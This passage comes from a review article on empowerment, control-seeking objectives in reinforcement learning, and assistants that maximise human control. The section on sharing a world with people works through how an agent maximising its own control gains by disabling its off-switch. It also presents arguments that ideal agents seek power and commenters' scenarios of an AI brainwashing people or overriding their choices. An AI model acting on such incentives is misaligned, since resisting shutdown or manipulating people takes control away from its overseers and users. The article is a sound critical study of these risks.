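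Jeon and Lee's method instead repeatedly halves a recording until only single steps are left. The agent learns the lengths of the shortest pieces first, then of pairs of pieces, and so on. A recording of 1,024 steps needs only ten rounds of joining, and at each round the agent adds two lengths without choosing among routes. A separate part of the training connects different recordings to find shortcuts. When the researchers had the agent learn long pieces before short ones, success in the largest humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%.

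The table gives the share of attempts that reached the target. The 2026 results come from much larger recordings, of up to a billion steps.

| Task | Best of six methods, 2024 | Best rival method, 2026 | Jeon and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in the largest maze | 12% | 79% | 93% |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 14% | 97% | 100% |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 12% | 55% | 87% |
| Arranging four cubes | 0% | 74% | 37% |
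| Arranging eight cubes | not tested | 15% | 5% |

Larger recordings probably explain much of the progress. One of the six methods from 2024 rose from 3% to 62% in the largest humanoid maze, although its 2026 results varied widely between training runs.

An agent can score high on these tests and still be far from able to reach every state. Each task has only five pairs of starting state and target, with slight variations. The agent receives a complete state as its target, including the angle of every joint, but in the mazes it is counted as successful if it gets to the right place in any posture.

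In the button puzzle, an agent's score can be weak evidence of how much control it has. Pressing a button changes its colour and those of its neighbours. The order of the presses makes no difference, and pressing the same button twice has no effect. An agent that knows what each of the 24 buttons does can therefore produce any of the 16,777,216 patterns by solving 24 equations. An agent that scores 87% on five patterns may have learned what every button does, or it may have learned a method that works for far fewer patterns. On a four-by-four grid, some combinations of presses cancel out, so only 4,096 of the 65,536 patterns are reachable. Even an agent with complete control would fail, on average, at fifteen out of sixteen patterns chosen at random.

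The agents do much worse when one step has to prepare for another. In CALVIN, where a robot arm has to complete four subtasks in a row, Jeon and Lee's method completed all four in 8% of attempts, compared with 3% for the best competing method. The rate was 1% when the agent had to rely on camera images.

These methods can also fail when actions have random results. Park and colleagues built a maze with teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. One method reached 86% of its targets in an ordinary maze of the same size but only 4% in this one. It assumes that every action has a fixed result, so it treats a lucky jump as a reliable shortcut. Jeon and Lee's method makes the same assumption.

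Results also depend on the quality of the recordings the agent learns from. A four-legged agent reached 96% of its targets in a medium-sized maze after learning from recordings of a noisy expert, but only 37% after learning from random wandering. An agent that pursued control without help would have to start by wandering randomly.

### Serving any reward

An agent that can reach any state can't necessarily do every task, because a reward may depend on where the agent spends its time along the way. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim of *zero-shot* reinforcement learning as an agent that can solve any task in its world after one period of training, with no further learning or planning. The forward-backward representation, introduced in 2021, is an influential method for this.

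The agent learns two functions, F and B, each of which produces a list of *d* numbers. F describes where the agent will go if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the policy with index *z*. B describes a state as a destination. Training adjusts them until the product F(s, a, z) · B(s′), multiplied by the share ρ(s′) of the training data that was in state s′, approximates the discounted time the agent will spend in s′. To get the expected total reward of an action, one multiplies these times by the rewards and adds them up:

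Σ ρ(s′) [F(s, a, z) · B(s′)] r(s′) = F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′).

The sum on the right doesn't depend on the agent's state or action, so the agent can calculate it once, as soon as it learns the reward. It uses the result as its index *z* and always takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small set of reward-labelled examples can be enough to specify the task.

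The length of the lists limits which tasks the agent can distinguish. In a world with 841 states, a reward function consists of 841 numbers, but if *d* is 50, the agent compresses them into 50. It cannot distinguish two tasks with the same 50 numbers, even if they are very different in the world. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction* also points out that the usual way of learning such features, which updates the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it, requires the designer to choose a class of policies or rewards in advance. Learning to predict the next state avoids that choice, but the features may then collapse until they no longer distinguish states well, and the agent does poorly on later tasks. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) accordingly aims only to produce approximately optimal policies for "a broad family of reward functions".

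*BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the forward-backward method to humanoid robots. After training in a simulator, the agent can follow a movement or maximise a new reward without retraining. Its training includes motion-capture recordings, which keep its policies close to the way people move. The recordings need no reward labels, but they still give the agent information about which of its many possible movements people care about, as the ban on lying down did in C3PO.

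### Balancing poles and driving taxis

Experiments with empowerment aim instead to get the agent into states from which it can do many things. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) compares this to a goalkeeper who knows nothing about the player taking a penalty and so stands in the middle of the goal. One of its main examples is balancing a pole, which Klyubin and his co-authors had studied in 2008 with a simplified set of states and known laws of motion. Jung and his co-authors used continuous positions and velocities and made the agent learn the laws of motion from experience.

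Empowerment is highest when the pole points straight up, because the agent can send it in many directions from there. Jung and colleagues argue that an agent that always moves towards higher empowerment will balance the pole from a wide range of starting positions, without a reward for doing so. This works because the most empowered state is also the one people usually want. Someone who wanted the pole held at a slant would have to provide a reward for that.

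They also calculated empowerment for a taxi on a five-by-five grid that has to carry a passenger between marked places. Over three steps, empowerment ranged from 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It was usually highest in the middle of the grid, but it also rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the taxi, near the destination. The taxi has to visit both places to do its job, although the calculation used no reward.

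The match is due in large part to the design of this small world. Apart from moving, the taxi can only pick up and drop off, and these actions have an effect only at the right places. Dropping off the passenger also ends the episode and puts the taxi back in the centre. Jung and his co-authors attribute the larger rise in empowerment at the destination to this reset. For a taxi rewarded only for empowerment, the value of a delivery would come from being returned to the centre, not from the passenger's arrival.

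### Guessing the action from its result

Calculating empowerment exactly becomes impractical in large worlds, so in 2015 Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende published a method that estimates it with neural networks. The method trains a *decoder*, a network that takes the states before and after a sequence of actions and predicts the actions. The decoder can predict well only if different actions have different results.

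Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, derives this kind of estimate for a single action from the fact that mutual information is symmetrical, so that I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s). If q is the probability that the decoder assigns to the action the agent really took, and π is the probability with which the agent chose it, then

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ average of log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s),

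and the two sides are equal when the decoder is as good as possible.

Suppose an agent in the corner of a grid chooses with equal probability among four moves and staying put. If it reaches a new cell, the decoder can identify the move. If it hasn't moved, it may have stayed put or walked into either wall, so the decoder can at best assign each a probability of one third. The estimate of empowerment is then 1.37 bits. If the agent instead chooses equally among staying put and the two moves that lead to new cells, the estimate rises to 1.58 bits, which is the true empowerment. A poor decoder lowers the estimate, so an agent that relies on one may avoid places where it has a lot of control.

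### Seeking out states with many skills

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues replace sequences of actions with skills that can react to what happens. They train two policies together. One learns skills and thereby estimates how much control each state offers. The other tries to get to states where the estimate is high. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The position-seeking policy acts for 100 steps, starting from a fresh copy of the world.
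2. From the state it has reached, the skill policy carries out a randomly chosen skill for the next 300 steps, or up to 900 in the largest world.
3. A classifier learns to guess which skill it was from the state where the skill began and a later state.
4. The skill policy gets a higher reward the more confidently the classifier identifies the right skill, so the skills come to have different results.
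5. The average reward expected from eight random skills serves as the estimate of the state's empowerment, and the position-seeking policy receives this estimate as its reward.

With only four skills, the estimate would be 2 bits if the classifier always identified the right one and zero if it did no better than chance. In theory, the estimate never exceeds the state's potential empowerment on average, and training never makes the skills worse. But the proof of the claim about training assumes a perfect classifier, and Ji and her co-authors acknowledge that this assumption fails in practice.

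Switching from one policy to the other within an episode was essential. When the researchers trained the skills only from the usual starting state, the agents still learned useful skills, but the position-seeking policy no longer reliably reached good positions, because training provided no information about what the skills could do from other states.

The largest test used a fast version of Crafter, a game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player collects materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights zombies and skeletons. The game has 17 actions and 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. After a billion steps, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode without receiving any reward for them. The best result that Ji and her co-authors found for earlier methods without a task reward was about 5.5.

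This comparison somewhat favors the new method. To train the classifier, the researchers repeatedly copied a state the agent had reached and tried more skills from it. This added 0.9 simulated steps for every step they counted, so the agents experienced nearly twice as many steps as the headline figure. An agent outside a simulator couldn't copy states this way.

The number of achievements also doesn't directly measure control. In one variant, the researchers left out the part of the reward that makes the estimate a valid lower bound on empowerment. The agents in that variant unlocked more than 9 achievements, the highest number in the study, although their estimates no longer measured empowerment.

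The agents' behaviour is more informative than the count. In one episode, the agent used its position-seeking policy to collect wood, build a crafting table and make a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led it to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, build a furnace or defeat an enemy. Early in training, agents surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables, which the researchers interpret as building a house for protection from enemies. They also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. An agent that seeks control has a reason to survive because it loses all control when it dies.

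To test whether the agents were only trying to stay alive, Ji and her co-authors trained other agents with a reward for every step they survived. These agents learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting, so pursuing control contributed something beyond pursuing survival.

The method also worked with simulated bodies. A four-legged "ant" went to the centre of an arena and stayed there, then used its skills to move outwards in different directions. Agents trained with Mohamed and Rezende's method barely moved. Agents trained with a later method called LatentGCE sometimes kicked a ball into a corner, where they should have had less control over it. Neither method had complete public code, so Ji and her co-authors had to write their own versions, which may have performed worse than the originals would have.

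### Choosing which variables count

In Crafter, the agent received 1,345 numbers, but the classifier received only the 12 that describe the agent's inventory. A skill therefore counted as different only if it led to a different inventory. Ji and her co-authors made this choice because they did not want agents to seek control over their own health, hunger and thirst. Full control over health includes the ability to lower it at will, and an agent could learn a separate skill for each level of injury.

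This choice brings the agents' goal close to the game's own list of achievements. The 12 numbers cover six materials and six tools, and obtaining each of these for the first time is an achievement. Four more achievements are for placing something, which uses up materials. So 16 of the 22 achievements involve changing the inventory, and an agent that learns to vary its inventory will unlock some of them incidentally. Even the house may be partly a side effect, since placing plants and tables also changes the inventory. Fighting is better evidence that agents learn to survive for the sake of control, because killing a zombie adds nothing to the inventory.

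The ant experiments give the clearest evidence that the choice of variables matters. In the first, all 42 variables counted toward the goal, including the angles of the ant's joints and the position of a ball in the arena. The ant went to the centre and its skills spread out from there, without needing the ball. In the second, only the ball's position counted, and the ant went to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions. The arena was the same, but the ant started closer to the ball in the second experiment. When Ji and her co-authors gave a robot gripper three blocks and counted only their positions, the gripper moved behind the blocks and learned to knock them in different directions.

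Without such limits, agents can score highly through trivial variation. By the earlier theorems, empowerment has no upper limit in a continuous world if arbitrarily small differences count. In one version of the experiment with all 42 variables, the classifier learned to recognise skills from tiny movements, so the estimated empowerment was high while the ant did almost nothing. A more flexible classifier also gave higher estimates for the ant, although the ant covered less ground. In the experiment with the ball, skills trained with this classifier moved the ball through 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard version.

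The standard version avoids this in two ways. It adds random noise to the states that the classifier sees, so that skills count as different only if their results differ by more than the noise. It also uses a classifier that can tell skills apart only if they move the agent in different directions through a simplified map of the world. Crafter needs no added noise, because items in an inventory come in whole numbers. For the ant and the gripper, the designers had to choose the amount of noise, which sets the smallest difference that counts. Jung and his co-authors already needed noise in 2010, because without it every action in a continuous world has a distinct result and every state gets the maximum score.

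These choices reintroduce part of the task. The designers counted only control over the ball, but left the ant to learn how to walk, reach the ball and kick it. Nothing in the objective favoured one direction over another, so a designer who wanted the ant to score would still have to specify where the goal was. Choosing two variables takes much less work than writing a reward for every task the ant might get, and the same choice serves all the tasks that involve moving the ball, but no others. The experiments therefore support the claim that control can replace a detailed reward once someone has decided what is worth controlling, but they don't show that an agent can make that decision by maximising control.

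### The switch with too many settings

An agent left to choose what to control might pick something useless. Belikov describes an agent that keeps flipping a switch with many settings because the switch is easy to control and gives immediate, predictable feedback. An agent rewarded for the control it exerts will keep flipping the switch, while one rewarded for being in a position to exert control will stay within reach of it. Similarly, a robot can get a high score by filling a notebook with random symbols, and two agents can do so by sending each other arbitrary messages.

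The notebook problem is especially relevant to agents that produce text. In work cited by Ji and colleagues, Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner estimated the empowerment of agents built on language models, but did not train agents from scratch to maximise it. Anyone training such an agent would have to decide whether its own writing counts as part of the world. If it does, an agent that types 100 random letters conveys 470 bits, far more than it could by choosing which of a thousand flights to book.

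Belikov doubts that changing the agent's objective can solve the problem, and compares the agent to people who love video games but still have to stop and eat. Belikov instead proposes giving the agent a limited supply of energy. Every action uses some of it, and when it runs low, the agent's movements become unreliable or some actions stop working. This reduces the agent's empowerment, which gives it a reason to leave the switch and recharge. Other agents might also help by competing for the switch or disturbing it, unless they divide the toys among themselves and leave each other alone. Both ideas are proposals for experiments, not results.

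Mylonas and Moreno-Bote included such an energy limit when they compared empowerment with the maximum occupancy principle. Their agents can store up to 30 units of energy, lose one unit at each step and gain 15 when they find food. There are two food sources, but the food comes and goes, and an agent must visit a source to see whether it has food. The empowerment agents stayed near one source, while agents following the occupancy principle roamed widely when they had more than about 15 units and headed for food when they had less.

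The energy limit made the empowerment agents look after themselves, but they settled next to the base. Belikov had hoped for a cycle of foraging, playing and returning to base. The agents' five-step horizon may explain the difference. Looking five steps ahead means comparing 3,125 sequences of actions, and looking ten steps ahead would mean comparing almost 10 million, for each of about 94,000 combinations of position, energy and belief about the food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged that this required too much computation, so their experiment doesn't show whether an empowerment agent that could see both food sources would travel between them.

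## Agents that maximise human control instead of their own

Nearly all the agents described so far were alone in their environments. When an agent that maximises its own control shares an environment with people, they affect how much control it has. Suppose an agent can reach any of 13 cells, which gives it 3.70 bits of empowerment. If there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first, its empowerment falls to 3.33 bits, so it gains 0.37 bits by disabling the switch. If another person will walk to any of 13 cells on its instructions, the agent can bring about 169 combinations of positions, and its empowerment doubles from 3.70 to 7.40 bits. The calculation includes each person's effect on the agent's control but not what that person wants.

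### Power as a final end

The power-seeking theorems treat control as a means to reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent can also seek power as a direct result of maximising empowerment. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by how well it fits experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Self-AIXI approximates it by learning to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the divergence between Self-AIXI's present policy and the best one, and show that the same divergence appears in a formula for estimating empowerment:

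estimated empowerment = true empowerment − divergence from the best policy.

As the agent learns, the divergence shrinks to zero, and the paper concludes that an ideal agent maximises empowerment. In its example, two regions offer the same short-term reward. An agent interested only in reward might be indifferent between them, while one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more possible actions. The paper adds that the concern applies even to an AI scientist that pursues truth out of pure curiosity.

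The argument assumes that the agent gives the true environment some probability from the start, has unlimited computing power and memory, and can approximate empowerment. Even with these assumptions, the formula supports a weaker conclusion than the title claims. When the divergence reaches zero, the agent's estimate equals its true empowerment, but its true empowerment need not have risen. For example, an agent rewarded for parking in a narrow charging bay would learn to park there and correctly estimate that it had little control.

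But an agent whose objective is its own empowerment needs no further reason to seek power, whatever the formula shows. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train assistants based on language models to empower their users. They warn that training an assistant to empower itself "would create a general power-seeking agent".

### Cannell's argument

*Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani, 2017) proposes, as a remedy, that robots apply the measure to people instead. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes the proposal as combining the person's empowerment, the robot's empowerment and the influence of the person's actions on the robot. An earlier scheme for companion characters in games used the companion's influence on the player as the third quantity. Using the person's influence on the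 robot instead removes a direct incentive to manipulate people, although the robot still has a reason to protect its own control.

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, made a more ambitious argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. Cannell claims that at least one of these statements must be true:

1. In realistic worlds, it is false that agents with different final goals all tend to seek empowerment.
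2. An approximate drive for empowerment is not useful for AGI.
3. AGI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. The difference between an altruistic AGI and a selfish one comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell rejects the first statement because there is strong support for the tendency. If the tendency didn't exist, AGI would have less reason to seek power, which would be good for safety. Rejecting the first statement mostly means rejecting the second, because if empowerment helps with almost any goal, an approximation of it should help an agent plan. The third is hard to accept because a capable agent has to predict a world that contains itself and other agents. That leaves the fourth. A selfish AGI would predict possible futures, find itself in each, estimate its own empowerment there and act to increase it. An altruistic AGI would find other people in those futures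 and act to increase their empowerment instead.

This would make altruistic AGI easier to build, but it does not show that people would like the result. To argue that they would, Cannell uses the first premise again. The further ahead people plan, the more their best plans resemble each other, whatever their values, because the plans all begin with acquiring health, knowledge, wealth and influence. An AI that helped people acquire these things would therefore serve their long-term values without having to learn what they were.

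One commenter on the post objected that all four statements could be false at once. For example, an AGI might have an excellent model of people, but its designers might not be able to specify which part of that model to use in its objective. In another exchange, Cannell agreed that this problem is fundamental but said that anyone building a selfish AGI would face it too. Another commenter doubted that an AGI would learn a robust concept of empowerment, and asked how anyone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle.

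Cannell also concedes that altruistic and selfish AGI would behave alike at first, because both would begin by gathering knowledge and resources. Observers would not be able to tell them apart by their words and actions, so Cannell suggests examining their internal workings and testing them in closed simulations, where the differences might appear sooner.

### Power that nobody may spend

A voucher for any one of 16 holidays gives its owner 4 bits of control until they book one. An assistant that maximised the owner's options would advise them never to book. Charlie Steiner objected in a comment that an AI that only maximises someone's power will oppose whatever they want to use it for, because that might use it up. Cannell accepted that empowerment favours saving over spending, and proposed using it only for the long term and relying on learned human values for the short term. One could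 also make the AI discount the future as much as people do.

Another commenter replied that the dividing line would be hard to draw. An AI that looks only a short way ahead misses important kinds of power, while one that looks too far ahead never lets people spend their money. Cannell argued that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. Paying for an evening with friends turns money into social influence, whereas buying an expensive meal and eating it alone uses power up. The compromise is reasonable, but it loses much of the original idea's appeal, because the designer still has to learn people's values to know what they want to spend their power on.

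A second worry is that the AI would change people so that they acquired power more readily. One commenter said an AI could spend Monday gathering resources to give someone on Tuesday, or spend it brainwashing that person into being more power-hungry, so that they gathered more resources themselves from Tuesday onwards. Both raise the person's later empowerment, but only the first is good. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself, and that it would have to preserve the person's identity, since otherwise it would be empowering someone else.

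The first answer does not rule out brainwashing, because an AI could get more by doing both. Steiner objected that the second answer would make identity only a constraint. The AI would still try to remove every practical difference between Steiner and a being that only wants power, as long as the result still counted as Steiner. Cannell replied that an AI maximising someone's long-term empowerment has no reason to change their long-term values, but granted that it might have a reason to make that person care more about the distant future. The original post also says that human minds might eventually limit human empowerment, and that the AI would then try to change those minds in some ways, probably in people's long-term interest.

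People also deliberately close off some of their own options. Commenters mentioned tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them fewer places to go on holiday. The researchers do not want assistants to discourage people from having children.

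The most extreme case came from the commenter JenniferRM, who asked what such an AI would do if someone decided, after 500 happy years, to end their life. Cannell replied that an AI concerned only with that person's empowerment would never want them to give up. Cannell defended this by arguing that nearly all suicidal people would choose relief from their suffering if they believed it was possible, so an AI that fully shared human values would also prevent suicide. Another commenter pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries. The defence also does not extend to the couple who want a child, since they are not suffering from anything the AI could relieve. One could say that they are converting freedom to travel into some other kind of power, but if every choice is a conversion, the AI needs some other way to tell good conversions from bad ones.

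A different objection is that the measure itself ignores what the person knows. A commenter imagined an AI that forces someone to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. If the box has 1,024 keys that lead to 1,024 different futures, the person has 10 bits of empowerment but no idea what any key does. As with the randomly rewired lamp, the right answer is zero, and only a measure that accounts for the person's knowledge would give it. Cannell similarly suggests that although some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, a realistic estimate of our power should exclude it because nobody could work it out.

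### Clearing a path without knowing the goal

Experiments show that an assistant can be useful without knowing what a person wants. Du and colleagues simulated a person who walks towards a goal on a grid but is trapped by blocks too heavy for them to move. An assistant can move the blocks. It can see the blocks and the person, but not the goal. It estimates the person's empowerment from 1,000 simulated futures.

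Du and colleagues compared this with assistants that guess the goal from the person's movements. They ran 100 trials with random goals in each of two settings. In the first, two blocks trapped the person in a corner, and in the second, four blocks surrounded the person in the centre. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

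| Assistant | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.9) |
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Treats every space as a possible goal | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |

The assistants that guessed the person's goal sometimes put a block on the goal itself. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither made progress. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment avoided this problem but took longer. Du and colleagues concluded that guessing is better when the list of possible goals is short and correct, and suggested combining the two methods.

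They then tested the idea on people with Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and side thrusters. A copilot program could override the player's commands. It was rewarded for landing in the right place, but it was not given the flags' positions and had to rely on the player's last 20 commands. One version received a bonus for control. Because empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, the bonus was based on how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random simulations.

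The bonus raised the share of successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7% with a simulated pilot that chose a wrong command 30% of the time. It made no real difference (37.3% compared with 38.4%) with a simulated pilot that repeated its previous command 85% of the time. Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot and landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it. The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the lander. Players agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier, but the difference in how much control they felt they had was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

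These results came from giving control a small weight. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a hovering lander can still end up in many places and a landed one can't. So the bonus improved a copilot already rewarded for landing but could not replace that reward.

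In the comments on Cannell's post, one critic cited the hovering as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell blamed the game's short length. He argued that landing safely would give the pilot the most control in the long run if fuel were limited, a crash meant death and the pilot had years of work to do afterwards. These changes would solve the problem for this lander, but only because landing would open up new options. They would not help someone whose goal left them with fewer options.

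### Helpers that get in the way

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) reports the same conflict in a simpler world. A "leader" tried to reach an apple, and a helper tried to maximise the number of cells the leader could reach within a fixed number of steps. In one grid, the apple was behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future stood on the switch and let the leader through.

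In another grid, the door was always open, but the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. Helpers that counted only the cells within a few steps, but gave a lot of weight to the leader's future choices, stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. Few cells are within a few steps of a dead end, so by their measure entering the corridor would have reduced the leader's choices. With a horizon of 12 steps, enough to cover the whole grid, a helper that gave future choices a lot of weight stayed out of the way. The method of Du and colleagues was also sensitive to the horizon. Among horizons from 1 to 12 steps, its helper both opened the door and left the corridor clear only at a horizon of 2.

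A longer horizon works here because the leader can walk out of the corridor again. If a gate locked behind the leader, even a helper that looked far ahead would have a reason to block the way, because entering would permanently reduce the leader's options. Many important human decisions also permanently reduce a person's options.

For larger worlds, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure, the entropy of the leader's next action. In a foraging game, the leader could collect an apple only while the helper stood on another side of it. A helper rewarded only for this entropy did about as well as one rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. This may be because they received feedback at every step instead of only when a pursuer caught the leader. In a third test, the helper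 divided three kinds of goods between two consumers with different tastes. The consumers failed to get what they wanted about 34% of the time when the helper divided the goods at random, and 7% to 8% of the time when it maximised their choice. A helper trained on their tastes did no better.

But this measure does not distinguish between having options and being undecided. A leader with five available actions scores 2.32 bits if it is equally likely to take any of them, but only 0.67 bits if it takes its favourite 90% of the time and splits the rest equally among the other four. A helper could therefore raise its reward by keeping the leader from forming a clear preference.

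### Cooks and programmers

Myers and colleagues instead measured effective empowerment, here the mutual information between the person's present action and a later state. At each step, their assistant receives a reward that estimates

log [P(later state | present state, person's action) / P(later state | present state)].

The reward is high when the person's action made what happened later much more likely. For example, if the action raised the probability from 1/8 to 1/2, a ratio of 4, the reward is 2 bits. The assistant learns to estimate this ratio by comparing real pairs of present and later states with mismatched ones, so it doesn't need to simulate the future.

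This measure partly answers the objection about spending. The assistant receives no reward while the owner of the holiday voucher waits, and up to 4 bits when they book. However, as with entropy, it receives no reward when it can fully predict a person's next action, so it has no incentive to help someone who always books the same holiday.

Myers and colleagues also prove that higher effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, that every state is reachable, that the measure covers a long enough future, and that every way of distributing reward over states is equally likely. The last assumption again treats all states alike, and the result holds for the average over possible goals, not for any particular person's goal.

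In the block game, their assistant did about as well as Du and colleagues' with two blocks. With more blocks, their assistant did much better than Du and colleagues', which did worse than one that acted at random. They then tried Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant saw images of the kitchen, and its partner was a program trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average scores.

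| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Guessing the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant matched or beat the one that guessed the person's reward in two of the three kitchens and did nearly as well in the third, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well such guessing could work. But the new method also beat the random assistant in all three. In one kitchen, its assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. This increased the effect of the partner's action, even though filling the second pot might have produced a soup sooner.

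Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to assistants that suggest the next piece of code. When programmers write something predictable, their typing carries little information about how the program will turn out, so an assistant can write it for them without taking over any important choices. To create training examples, the researchers cut finished programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely the next words were. They kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to suggest only that continuation.

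The first test of the assistants used 554 programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer. On average, the programmer's success rate was 192% higher with the new method than with assistants trained on continuations of arbitrary length. The model that played the programmer had also written the programs used to train the assistants, so they had already been trained on its style.

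Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. One was trained with the new method, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to short suggestions. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted fewer characters from those they accepted. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so each person accepted about 17 of its suggestions and about 21 of the other's.

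The study is good evidence that people like an assistant that finishes the obvious part and stops. It is weaker evidence for empowerment as an objective, because the method measures only how predictable the text is, which gives an upper limit on how much control the writer exercises. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. The threshold in the human study also allowed continuations with a total probability as low as 6%, compared with 80% in the simulated tests.

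### Whose control?

Most of these experiments included only one person to help. Yang and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They tested two assistants, one that guessed the user's goal and one that maximised the user's empowerment. The tests used 400 randomly generated grid layouts, 100 for each of four conditions that gave the assistant different abilities. The bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the condition and the assistant.

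Neither objective was always safer. Removing the assistant's body from the grid reduced the rate for the empowerment assistant from 56% to 31%, but hardly changed the rate for the guessing assistant (61% and 58%). The lowest rate, 27%, also came from an empowerment assistant. It calculated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so it had already allowed for the bystander's movements and had no incentive to freeze them in place. This made the bystander safer even though the assistant gave no weight to the bystander's control.

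Suppose a user and a bystander share a row of ten cells, and an assistant can move the partition between them. If the assistant maximises the user's empowerment, it gives the user nine cells (3.17 bits) and the bystander one (0 bits). If it maximises the sum of their empowerment, it gives them five cells each, for a total of 4.64 bits. But maximising the sum does not always protect everyone. If the assistant could give three people either eight, eight and one cells (6 bits in total) or three cells each (4.75 bits), it would choose the first and leave one person with no control.

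Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, make the way of adding up power an explicit part of a robot's objective. Their robot has no task reward. It calculates a measure of power for each person, combines these into a single number and acts to keep that number high over time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) breaks the calculation into steps:

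1. For each person and each goal they might have, estimate how well they could achieve it from the present state.
2. Combine these estimates across goals to get the person's power.
3. Combine the power of all the people to get the total at that moment.
4. Combine the totals over future moments, and then over the possible ways the future could go.

Starting from goals avoids the problem of the encrypted box, because someone who doesn't know what the keys do can't use them to achieve anything. But the robot needs a model of how people would pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham also have to make assumptions about how rational people are and what they expect of each other. Someone has to choose which goals to include, as with a reward prior, and decide how much one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

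The choice of whose control to maximise can change what an AI does. Cannell suggests that an AI that empowered all of humanity might accept some people giving up their lives, since this would barely reduce humanity's total power, while one that empowered only a few people might try to end human reproduction. Myers and colleagues point out that their method can be limited to one chosen person, and that reversing a single sign would make the assistant minimise someone's control, which a politician could use against opponents.

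## Studies of whether people value control for its own sake

Assistants that maximise a person's control help only if that person wants control, and several objections to these assistants concerned people who wanted something else more. Psychologists and economists have studied whether people value control for its own sake by watching them play games, giving them machines to operate, and measuring what they will pay to keep the right to make a decision. In all these studies, a desire for control itself is hard to isolate, because people who want only other things will often seek control as a means to them.

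### A game of combining elements

In the online game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. For example, fire and earth make lava, and lava and sea make primordial soup. Players keep each new element and can use it in later combinations. The game has 720 elements, but only about one combination in 75 works. Players get no outside reward, yet some make thousands of attempts.

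Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players. They defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help to make. This measure is simpler than channel capacity, but it also counts possible outcomes. For example, combining life with clay makes "human", which leads to 83 other elements, while combining life with space makes "alien", which leads to one.

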